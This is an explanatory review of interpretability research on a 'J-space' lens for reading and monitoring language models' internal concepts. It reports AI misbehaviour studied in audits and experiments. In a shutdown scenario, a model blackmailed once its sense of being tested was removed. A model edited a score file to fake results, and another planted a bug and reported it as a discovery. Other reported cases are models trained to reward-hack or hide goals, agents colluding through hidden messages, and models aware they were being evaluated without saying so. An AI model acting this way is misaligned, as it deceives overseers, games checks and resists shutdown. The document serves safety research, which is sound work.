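The active vectors also make up only a small part of the activations. Beyond what random directions accounted for, they explained at most 10 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another. As Hugging Face points out, this figure is not a share of the model's dimensions or information. Swap experiments suggest that this small part still largely determines what Claude can report.

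Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, to get some idea of what lies outside the J-space. After they excluded features that only trigger the next word, at most about 15 per cent of the features aligned with a few J-lens vectors. Typical features outside the J-space tracked the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers. An overseer could ignore all of these. But the dictionary is an imperfect inventory, and although most of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping, some of it may not be harmless.

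Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude read only the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues investigated this with lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band.

When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present in the J-space at any given comma. The number stayed flat as the list went on because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so the model fits in more words by holding different ones at different layers. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words Claude had yet to read. When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour displaced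 most of the animals. Claude was evidently representing the category through its members rather than remembering dozens of separate items.

Dehaene and Naccache had suspected that 25 concepts was too high a count, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. They suggested that counting tokens had inflated the number, and that the contents of the J-space may be closer to one overall "state of mind" than to dozens of independent items. This makes individual words harder for a monitor to interpret. If "poison" appears in a readout, the model may be considering poison or representing a broader subject that includes it.

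The difficulty of the content also affects how much the J-space can hold at once. In another experiment, Claude copied out a sentence about a painting while following instructions to concentrate on two other things. When both were simple concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When one was a sum, 3² − 2, and either the answer or the other concept appeared at a token, the other did too in only 9 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent expected by chance. The answer reached the top five in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when Claude had only the sum to do. An ongoing calculation seems to displace other content, at least briefly.

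### How the contents spread

A short list of active words would help a monitor little if the rest of the model didn't use them. In global workspace theory, many processors read from the workspace, so Gurnee and colleagues checked the model's weights for signs that many of its parts read from the J-space.

They began with the MLP, the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. They fed it J-lens vectors from the layer below, measured the size of its output, and divided that by the typical output size for random vectors of the same length. They call this ratio the gain. It was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. Directions that individual neurons write to had a gain of about 1 throughout. The measurement is approximate because an MLP's response to a vector also depends on what else is in the activation.

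In the early part of the band, some sparse autoencoder features had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. These were the features most closely aligned with the J-space, which suggests that the model's real shared representations are close to the J-lens vectors but not identical to them.

Attention consists of many separate heads. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the band on how strongly it amplified J-lens vectors and how faithfully it copied them (for example, whether "spider" came out resembling "spider" more than any other word). They called the top 1 per cent broadcast heads. As a control, they rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors at random, which changes their directions but keeps the angles between them. No group of heads passed on the rotated vectors nearly as well.

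They then switched off the broadcast heads and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's preferred next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The broadcast heads affected the contents of the J-space much more than they affected the text Claude was about to produce. But they mattered a great deal when Claude had to report something from an earlier position. In one test, the experimenters planted a concept in the J-space while Claude read a question, then asked Claude to name it. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced how often Claude named the concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Even with the broadcast heads off, two thirds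 of the top words in the J-space remained at the worst-affected layers, so much of its contents must reach a position by other routes or be computed there.

Nanda suggests why training would produce shared representations like these. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at once, before it has computed which ones it will need. Many later circuits could use the basketball fact, and many other names also lead to "basketball", so it is efficient for all these circuits to write to and read from one standard direction. Words are a natural basis for the standard because the model must eventually output its results as tokens.

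The same reasoning implies that some concepts could bypass the J-space. Nanda notes that if only one circuit ever produces a concept and only one other circuit ever reads it, the two do not need the shared direction and may use a private one. There would then be no particular reason to expect the J-lens to find that private direction.

### A workspace without loops

Dehaene and Naccache consider Claude's lack of recurrence a key difference from the brain. In the brain, signals loop between regions, which can keep a thought active and develop it for as long as necessary. Within one forward pass, the contents of the J-space move only from earlier layers to later ones.

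They think two things partly make up for this. First, successive layers can act as successive moments. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the J-lens ranked 21 first at about layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Second, each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which forms a loop through the text.

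The J-space spans a little over half the model's depth, so a calculation that stays in it has to fit into those layers. Attention lets later positions retrieve what the J-space held earlier, so the model doesn't have to keep repeating it the way a person might repeat a phone number to remember it. But retrieval doesn't remove the limit on depth, so a longer calculation still has to go through the text.

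## Which computations use the J-space and which bypass it

When Claude works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. That alone doesn't show the answer depends on "spider", so Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space and checked whether the answer changed too.

### Swapping spider for ant

Their main method exchanges two words and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Two numbers describe how much of an activation h lies along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Suppose they are 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". The swap exchanges them, which gives a new activation:

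h′ = h − 4.5 · v(spider) + 4.5 · v(ant)

Gurnee and colleagues did this at every token position and let the rest of the model run as usual. Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Nobody had put a 6 into the model, so later layers must have used "ant" to get it.

Swaps also changed a plan, a translation and a decision. Claude followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". When the experimenters swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its J-space contained the English word "big". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made Claude answer with the Chinese for "long". For the decision, the prompt told Claude that its previous choice had made it happy or sad,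 and asked it to choose again between A and B. The J-space contained words for repeating or switching, and swapping them reversed the choice in both directions.

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-hop questions, which require the model to work out one unstated fact before it can answer. They replaced the model's representation of that fact with that of a random fact of the same kind, then counted how often the model's top answer changed to match. This happened in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the swap failed, it may have missed part of the representation, or the model may have reached its answer another way.

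Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" and "ant") took effect earlier than swapping the answers ("8" and "6") directly, by a median of about 17 per cent. This indicates that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swaps had worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

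### The split-probe test

Most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, and the swaps don't show whether that part could have the same effects. Gurnee and colleagues therefore needed to find a representation of each concept without using the J-lens. To build a probe for China, they took prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations from these prompts, then subtracted the average for all the concepts in the test.

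The researchers then split the probe into a J-space part, which was as much of the probe as they could rebuild from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped one concept for another using the whole J-lens vectors, only the J-space part, or only the remainder. They had run a similar test on verbal report, in which Claude thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it.

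| What the swap exchanged | Two-hop answer matched the new concept | New item entered the top five when Claude named its choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% | 0% |

The clamp in the last row shows how changing the remainder affected the answer. If experimenters change the remainder from China to France, later layers may detect France and write it into the J-space, which then determines the answer. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. Later layers could then read the altered remainder but not update those coordinates. The success rate fell from 28 per cent (about 25 of the 90 questions) to 6 per cent (about 5).

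This shows that most of the remainder's effect on these answers went through the J-space. For a monitor, it means a concept altered outside the J-space usually has to appear inside it before it can change the answer to this kind of question.

The remainder may still be able to affect the model's answer. The clamp keeps the J-space at "China" rather than emptying it, so the J-space represents China while the remainder represents France. The result shows that the answer usually follows the J-space when the two conflict, but not what the remainder would do if the J-space contained neither country.

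### One vector for many questions

If many parts of the model use the same J-space vector, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the model did give China's capital, language and continent after the swap. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The model gave the right answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

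Results were best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the number results. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would be a real bypass. Or it may have a shared representation of seven that doesn't line up with the vector for the word "seven", in which case the J-lens is slightly misaligned and a better lens could detect the representation.

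The lens misses some concepts because its readouts and swaps both get much worse when a concept's name takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens, a variant with vectors for whole words, worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" couldn't do this. But number words are short, so length alone is unlikely to explain their poor results.

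### Automatic and flexible processing

In global workspace theory, routine operations can run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same division in Claude by finding tasks that need the same information but use it differently.

The researchers first used passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question. Claude then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

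Across eight passages, Claude's answers about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, while its continuations of the passages and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all of these tasks, so a monitor couldn't have told from the readout whether Claude was using it. Because the swap covered only the question, Claude may still have gotten the language from the J-space at the passage's positions.

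A test with line lengths avoids that problem because the swap covered every position. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such a text with three different instructions and swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Claude's response | Response after the swap |
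| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | No change |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern was similar in all eleven passages. Claude had information about the line length in every task, but the number appeared in the J-space only when Claude had to report it or use it in a further step. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a neat demonstration of information moving from an automatic to an accessible form on demand. A monitor therefore can't conclude from an empty readout that the model lacks a piece of information, or even that it isn't acting on it.

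Samples of eight and eleven passages are enough to show that bypass happens, because the differences between tasks were so large, but they are too small to show how common it is.

### Removing the strongest contents

To test more kinds of tasks, Gurnee and colleagues deleted contents of the J-space instead of swapping them. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the part of the activation that lay along them. They kept the vectors for any words among the ten most likely next tokens in a run without the deletion, so that it would affect Claude's reasoning more than its choice of the next word. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

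The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near perfect to near zero, but it affected ordinary text prediction much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something Claude had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space vectors, Claude's continuations were still plausible but more generic.

The researchers then tried fourteen tasks. Even the heavy deletion had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence was grammatical. But it lowered Sonnet 4.5's performance well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on multi-step reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions without answer options, summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

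Some of these results would be hard to guess. Translation got much worse, although it is routine for a language model. Performance fell on trivia but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although both test facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a computation as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. That definition describes the results but can't predict new ones, and they say they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't assume it would use the J-space when deciding to fail a test on purpose just because that decision seems effortful.

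The remaining comparison used school-level maths problems. Claude's accuracy fell much less after the deletion when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model doesn't need to hold an intermediate result in the J-space once it has written it down. This is encouraging for a monitor that can read both the J-space and the text, because a step that no longer needs the J-space appears in the text.

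A task that survives the deletion may still use the J-space. The procedure removed ten of the roughly 25 vectors that are typically active, so the task may have used the weaker ones that remained. A model can also rebuild what an experimenter has deleted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Deleting a concept during only the second loop changed none of Ouro's answers, because later loops computed the concept again.

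The same experiments included Qwen, an ordinary transformer. Deleting the vector for the concept in the question left 72 per cent of its answers unchanged, while deleting an unrelated word's vector left all of them unchanged. With ten vectors deleted, 64 per cent of answers stayed correct, compared with 97 per cent in the control. The effect therefore depends on which vectors are deleted, though most of Qwen's answers remained unchanged or correct in every test.

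### Is the result built into the lens?

The J-lens finds directions by measuring how strongly they affect the model's output, so it is unsurprising that changing those directions affects the output more than changing others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens's averaging favors directions whose effects on later layers are large and stay similar across later positions and across texts. The paper also proves that such a direction can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in the activations. The J-space's small share of the variance is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has a special workspace.

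The averaging can also make the lens miss directions with large effects. Suppose one direction raises the score for "yes" by 1 in every text, while another raises it by 10 in half of them and lowers it by 10 in the rest. The second has ten times the effect on any given text, but the lens misses it because its average effect is zero. A representation meaning "the user is mistaken" might cancel out in this way, since it would make "yes" more likely after some questions and "no" more likely after others.

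The lens also captures little of a token's effect on distant text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the strength in the Jacobians comes from a token's effect on its own position and a few other positions that stand out. The lens is also computed from 128-token sequences, which leave out any effects on more distant text, though an agent's plan may not matter until thousands of tokens later.

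The objection most weakens the results on verbal report. The lens identifies directions that make a model output a word, so a swap should change which word it outputs. The J-space's role in reasoning is different because, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, the researchers discovered it only afterwards. The lens identifies the vector for "ant" by its effect of making the model more likely to output "ant". But when Claude answers "6", it never outputs "ant", and the way the lens is constructed doesn't guarantee that later layers will use that vector to look up a number of legs.

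The bypass results are also hard to explain by how the lens selects directions. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answers to questions but not its continuation of the text. If the lens had merely found the directions with the most influence over the output, the replacement should have affected the continuation at least as much as the answers.

These replies support the claim that models reason with J-space contents. But the gap between 61 and 28 per cent in the split-probe test still doesn't measure how much reasoning happens there, because the J-space part consists of directions chosen for their influence.

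### Errors in the lens

Some of the apparent bypass may come from flaws in the J-lens. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changes how the lens calculates effects backwards through the model, so that errors build up less. The modified lens gives clearer readings in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. A concept's absence from a J-lens readout is therefore only weak evidence that the model is processing it outside the J-space.

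The J-lens may not suit small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the one layer where the J-lens won, the average ranks differed by only one (220 and 221). The swap and deletion results come from much larger models, so they don't establish that small models have a J-space that works the same way.

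A more accurate list of words would still leave out how the words fit together. "Model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user, or that it suspects the user of planning to deceive it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom. The researchers gave three open models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the roles. They then trained probes to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted on, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

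| Activations the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole residual stream | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Random directions, as many as in the J-space part | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| J-space part | 59% | 57% | 57% |

The models clearly represented the roles, but a probe trained on the J-space did no better than one trained on random directions. Probes scored high only on pairs of people in the training data. On a new pair, a probe trained on the whole residual stream at the same position was right 28 per cent of the time, so the probes had not found a general code for roles.

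Dawlah and colleagues also deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at the word for the person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy fell from 99 to 74 per cent on questions about roles but stayed at 92 per cent on a comparison task. They found no damage specific to roles in the other two models. So in at least one model, the J-space helps keep track of roles even though the probes couldn't read them there. A monitor that sees "deceive" in a readout has good reason to look more closely, but it can't tell from the word alone who is deceiving whom.

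### Decisions and reports

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe a bypass that would worry an overseer more than those for grammar or line breaks. They studied how models respond when a tool or another agent offers an answer. For example, a calculator might return 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. The model can use the figure, reject it or recalculate.

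Kawada and Kellis tested whether models could recognise wrong answers and, separately, whether they used them. On one set of logic problems, models used 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The researchers then traced how an outside answer affects the model's own. In Llama, they found that the J-space contained the model's stated verdict but none of the state that determined whether it used the answer. They found the same separation in Qwen.

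The outside answer took over at about 80 per cent of the models' depth, well inside the range where the J-lens gives meaningful readings in Claude, so unreadable early layers don't explain the result. Using whatever answer is available may be automatic for these models, which would fit Gurnee and colleagues' account. But if a monitor detected "wrong" in the J-space, it would be reasonable to predict that the model would reject the answer, and that prediction would often be incorrect.

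An independent replication on Llama-3.3-70B found a similar gap between what affects a model and what it reports. The experimenter made vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy", split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and added one or the other to the model's activations. When asked about injected thoughts, the model named the concept 80 per cent of the time with the J-space part and never with the remainder. But on neutral text, the remainder raised the log-probability of the concept's own word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats, depending on the settings. An increase of 13.7 nats makes a word about 900,000 times more likely.

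Further trials combined the J-space part of one concept with the rest of another, for example "justice" with "loneliness". The model named a concept in only three of twelve trials, and each time it was the one in the J-space. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, identified both concepts.

The replication drew the boundary of the J-space differently from Gurnee and colleagues, and its result depends heavily on where that boundary lies. They allow a few J-lens vectors at a time, whereas the replication used a fixed set of 2,000 directions at one layer. The experimenter chose 2,000 after trying several numbers. An earlier run with 200 directions and 16 concepts gave the reverse pattern, with the model naming the concept from the remainder about half the time and never from the J-space part. The remainder also made the model much more likely to say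 the word, which is odd because the lens should detect that tendency. The split may have left some reportable content on the wrong side. The experiment does show that an injected concept can strongly affect a model's output while the model denies noticing it, but it doesn't locate the boundary precisely.

### Practised behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training reinforced the behaviour until it became a fixed circuit. They decline to claim that watching the J-space is enough for alignment monitoring. Reward hacking is an obvious candidate because a model can repeat the same trick across many training tasks.

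One reply is that a dangerous agent would have to do more than repeat familiar steps. To break into an unfamiliar network, it would have to combine facts about that network with its aims and change its plan as it went. That is much more like answering a two-hop question than breaking a line at the right column. The reply is weaker for harms that take only one familiar step, such as hard-coding a test's expected result.

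A monitor might also bring hidden information into the J-space by asking the model about it, as the question about line length did. This works only if the answer reflects what the model was doing before anyone asked. Kawada and Kellis found that altering a model's answer could change its later stated verdict to match. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

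The fourteen-task test compared different tasks in a finished model, so it can't show whether a single behaviour leaves the J-space as it becomes routine. Researchers could test this by training a model on one behaviour long after the model has mastered it, and checking at intervals whether a swap in the J-space still changes the behaviour.

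## Using the J-space to audit and train models

Training may turn a harmful habit into a routine that bypasses the J-space, but a model in an unfamiliar situation has to work out what to do. Companies set up such situations when they audit a model before release. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several of these audits and what the J-lens added to them.

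### The blackmail scenario

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down later that day. The auditors want to know whether Claude will threaten to expose the affair. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens while Claude was reading the emails, before it had written anything.

| What Claude had just read | Words in the readout |
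| --- | --- |
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black(mail), compromise, scandal |
| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| The announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| A timestamp close to the shutdown | destruction, death, shutdown |
| The last position before its own turn | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

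Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so its replies gave no hint of how far this had gone. The words are also hard to use as a warning, because "murder" and "leverage" appeared in a model that went on to behave well. The list doesn't show whether Claude was considering blackmail or had only noticed that the scenario encouraged it.

The second possibility is plausible because "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt. To check whether this suspicion affected Claude's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues picked 28 tokens that clearly referred to a test or an invented situation, such as "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They deleted the J-lens directions for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In its written reasoning, Claude called the situation a test in 71 per cent of runs before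 the deletion and 3 per cent after it. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

In most of the remaining runs Claude still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation, so its refusals didn't depend entirely on spotting the test. But a developer who reported no blackmail in 180 runs would have missed a tendency that appeared in 7 per cent of runs once Claude stopped treating the emails as fiction.

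Neel Nanda has a simpler explanation for part of this. Deleting the vector for "fictional" also makes Claude less likely to write the word, and a model that has just written that it is being tested will probably behave accordingly. The change in behavior might have come from the written reasoning rather than from silent suspicion, though Nanda still expects silent suspicion to have some effect. Blocking the same words in the output without changing the activations would help separate the two explanations.

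Auditors have good reason to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent, so anyone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

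### Audits of production models

Gurnee and colleagues also re-examined incidents from earlier audits. In one, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported made-up research progress. From the text alone, this looks like a hallucination or a cover-up. But the J-lens readout inside the search results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Nanda writes that this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading, and he considers the case strong evidence that the lens is useful for generating hypotheses.

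In another incident, from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens readout showed "realistic" during the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. A monitor that could see the file would have caught the edit anyway, but the lens added evidence about intent, since "realistic" suggests that the model chose the numbers to look plausible.

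In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word that suggested deception.

The readings can come early because assistant training changes what the J-space contains while the model reads. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared in Claude's J-space halfway through the message. With 1,000 mg, "safe" appeared instead. The base model, which hadn't had this training, showed "pain" and "now" for both doses.

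Sometimes the objection never appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude questions with no accepted right answer and made it begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards, much more than when the forced choice matched Claude's preference. Claude still went on to argue for the forced choice in 88 per cent of cases.

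These examples show what the lens can find. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Tylenol and forced-choice prompts as comparisons, but they selected the other cases from audits and give no count of how often "fake" or "manipulation" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong.

### Two models with planted goals

A better test compares a model that has a known fault with a similar model that doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues had two such pairs.

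MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the first misaligned model by training it on invented documents about cheating at coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning in real coding environments. It learned to cheat on many tasks and became misaligned in ways it had not been trained to be. According to Anthropic's summary, it wrote subtly sabotaged code. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

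Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean baseline with versions of this model taken after the document, coding and safety-training stages. They used 40 ordinary coding requests, half of which included a test that the code had to pass. At the start of each response, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the top ten in the workspace layers. When the reply had to begin with "I", the three misaligned versions showed many of these words and the baseline showed almost none. For a request to write a function that checks credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other versions' readouts were mostly words for deceit.

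The signal was already substantial in the version trained only on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read about rather than a plan to deceive. But the signal grew after the coding stage and shrank after safety training, as one would expect if it tracked misalignment. No version showed it on requests unrelated to code. Nanda was not especially impressed, because he suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect by other means.

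Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have fixed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues gave it neutral questions such as 17 times 23, requests that touched on a bias (such as a recipe for banana bread), and questions about itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" reached the top 25 at the start of its response.

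Both words appeared consistently in all three categories, most often when the request touched on a bias. Neither appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older method, showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

Nanda found this result very impressive because uncovering the goal had taken many researchers quite a while. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the goal and counted how often the two words that name it appeared. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to pick those words out of a list dominated by "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Nanda also cautions that this kind of narrow training can make a model think about the subject of the training all the time, and a goal learned in ordinary training might not have that effect.

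### How often the lens is right

Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the property it is meant to detect than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

To estimate how strongly Claude suspected it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with a natural language autoencoder's written descriptions of the same activations. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as ones where Claude seemed to suspect a test without saying so. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUC of 0.853. This measures agreement between two interpretability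 tools, either of which could be wrong.

Some further checks supported the score. The score fell for all eleven sets of test prompts when researchers rewrote them to look like real use, and the drop was statistically significant for eight of them. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

Even with an AUC of 0.853, there would be many false alarms because the flagged positions are so rare. On a typical curve with this AUC, a threshold that catches three quarters of them also catches about a fifth of all other positions. Applied to all 94,000 positions, it would give about 150 correct alarms and nearly 19,000 false ones. Role-play is a likely source of false alarms, since "fictional" also ranks high in the readout when a user asks Claude to play a character.

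*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested the lens against a label that didn't come from another interpretability tool. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear from activations just before the model began to reason, using ten linear probes and 22 ways of scoring J-lens words, including Anthropic's pair.

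| Source of prompts | Best J-lens score | Anthropic's words | Best probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Even these figures somewhat overstate the lens's performance, because picking the best of 22 scores after seeing the results favours it, and on BBH the first word of the prompt was almost enough to predict whether the symbol would appear. But the symbol mostly tracked the format of exam questions, and the model rarely produced it on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked on the user's intentions, so the lens might do better on the kind of suspicion Claude showed in the blackmail scenario. For now, the results depend heavily on the choice of words, and a pair that worked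 on Claude was close to useless on Qwen.

The lens did better at detecting agents that were secretly colluding. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* tested 100 agents, all copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, once with private instructions to collude and once with honest instructions. Just before the agents replied, words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readouts of 86 colluders, but also in those of 33 honest agents. Words for remorse appeared in the readouts of 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. A monitor that checked only for remorse would miss about half the colluders but would seldom flag an honest agent.

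In a card game from the same study, one agent used harmless-looking table talk to tell another whether the card count was low or high. The experimenters then swapped "negative" (a low count) and "hot" (a high count) in the receiver's J-space. After the swap, the receiver read 57 per cent of the low counts as high, up from 2 per cent. Random swaps did not have this effect. Someone reading the conversation would have seen only small talk, but the decoded message passed through the receiver's J-space.

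The study also includes a detector that needs no labelled examples. It looks for concepts that two agents share but the rest of the group does not. Averaged over four models, its AUC was 0.921, against 0.993 for probes trained on known cases of collusion. That is a good result for a method that could be used on new kinds of misconduct. But when the agents had different roles and the detector had only one observation of each, its AUC fell to 0.519, against 0.729 for the trained probes.

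The lens may also detect a sensitive subject rather than dishonesty about it. *A topic detector not a lie detector*, a pilot study, tested a single 14-billion-parameter model on questions where it tends to follow political guidelines, such as whether Taiwan is an independent country. Each question was paired with a harmless one, in this case about Iceland. On proper nouns, the lens distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.97, but questions about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced 89 per cent of the same signal. The pilot is too small to settle much, and it used a variant of the lens that tracks only words chosen in advance. However, it included innocent text on the same subject as a control, which the Opus 4.6 examples lack.

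### Running the lens as a monitor

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that ten text sequences, instead of Anthropic's 1,000, seem to work well for the lens, which keeps the compute it needs manageable even for the largest models. The volume of output is a bigger problem. A task of 100,000 tokens produces 50 million words if the lens gives 25 words at each of 20 layers for every token, so another model would have to do most of the reading.

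Gurnee and colleagues had Opus 4.6 act as an investigator and judge eighteen claims about what a model had been thinking in six transcripts. It could request readouts at any position. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural language autoencoder. On another, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the autoencoder. In that transcript, a user showed Claude a function that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd one, and Claude answered 42. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator judged inconclusive. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, though, because the answers treated as correct came from earlier work with that tool.

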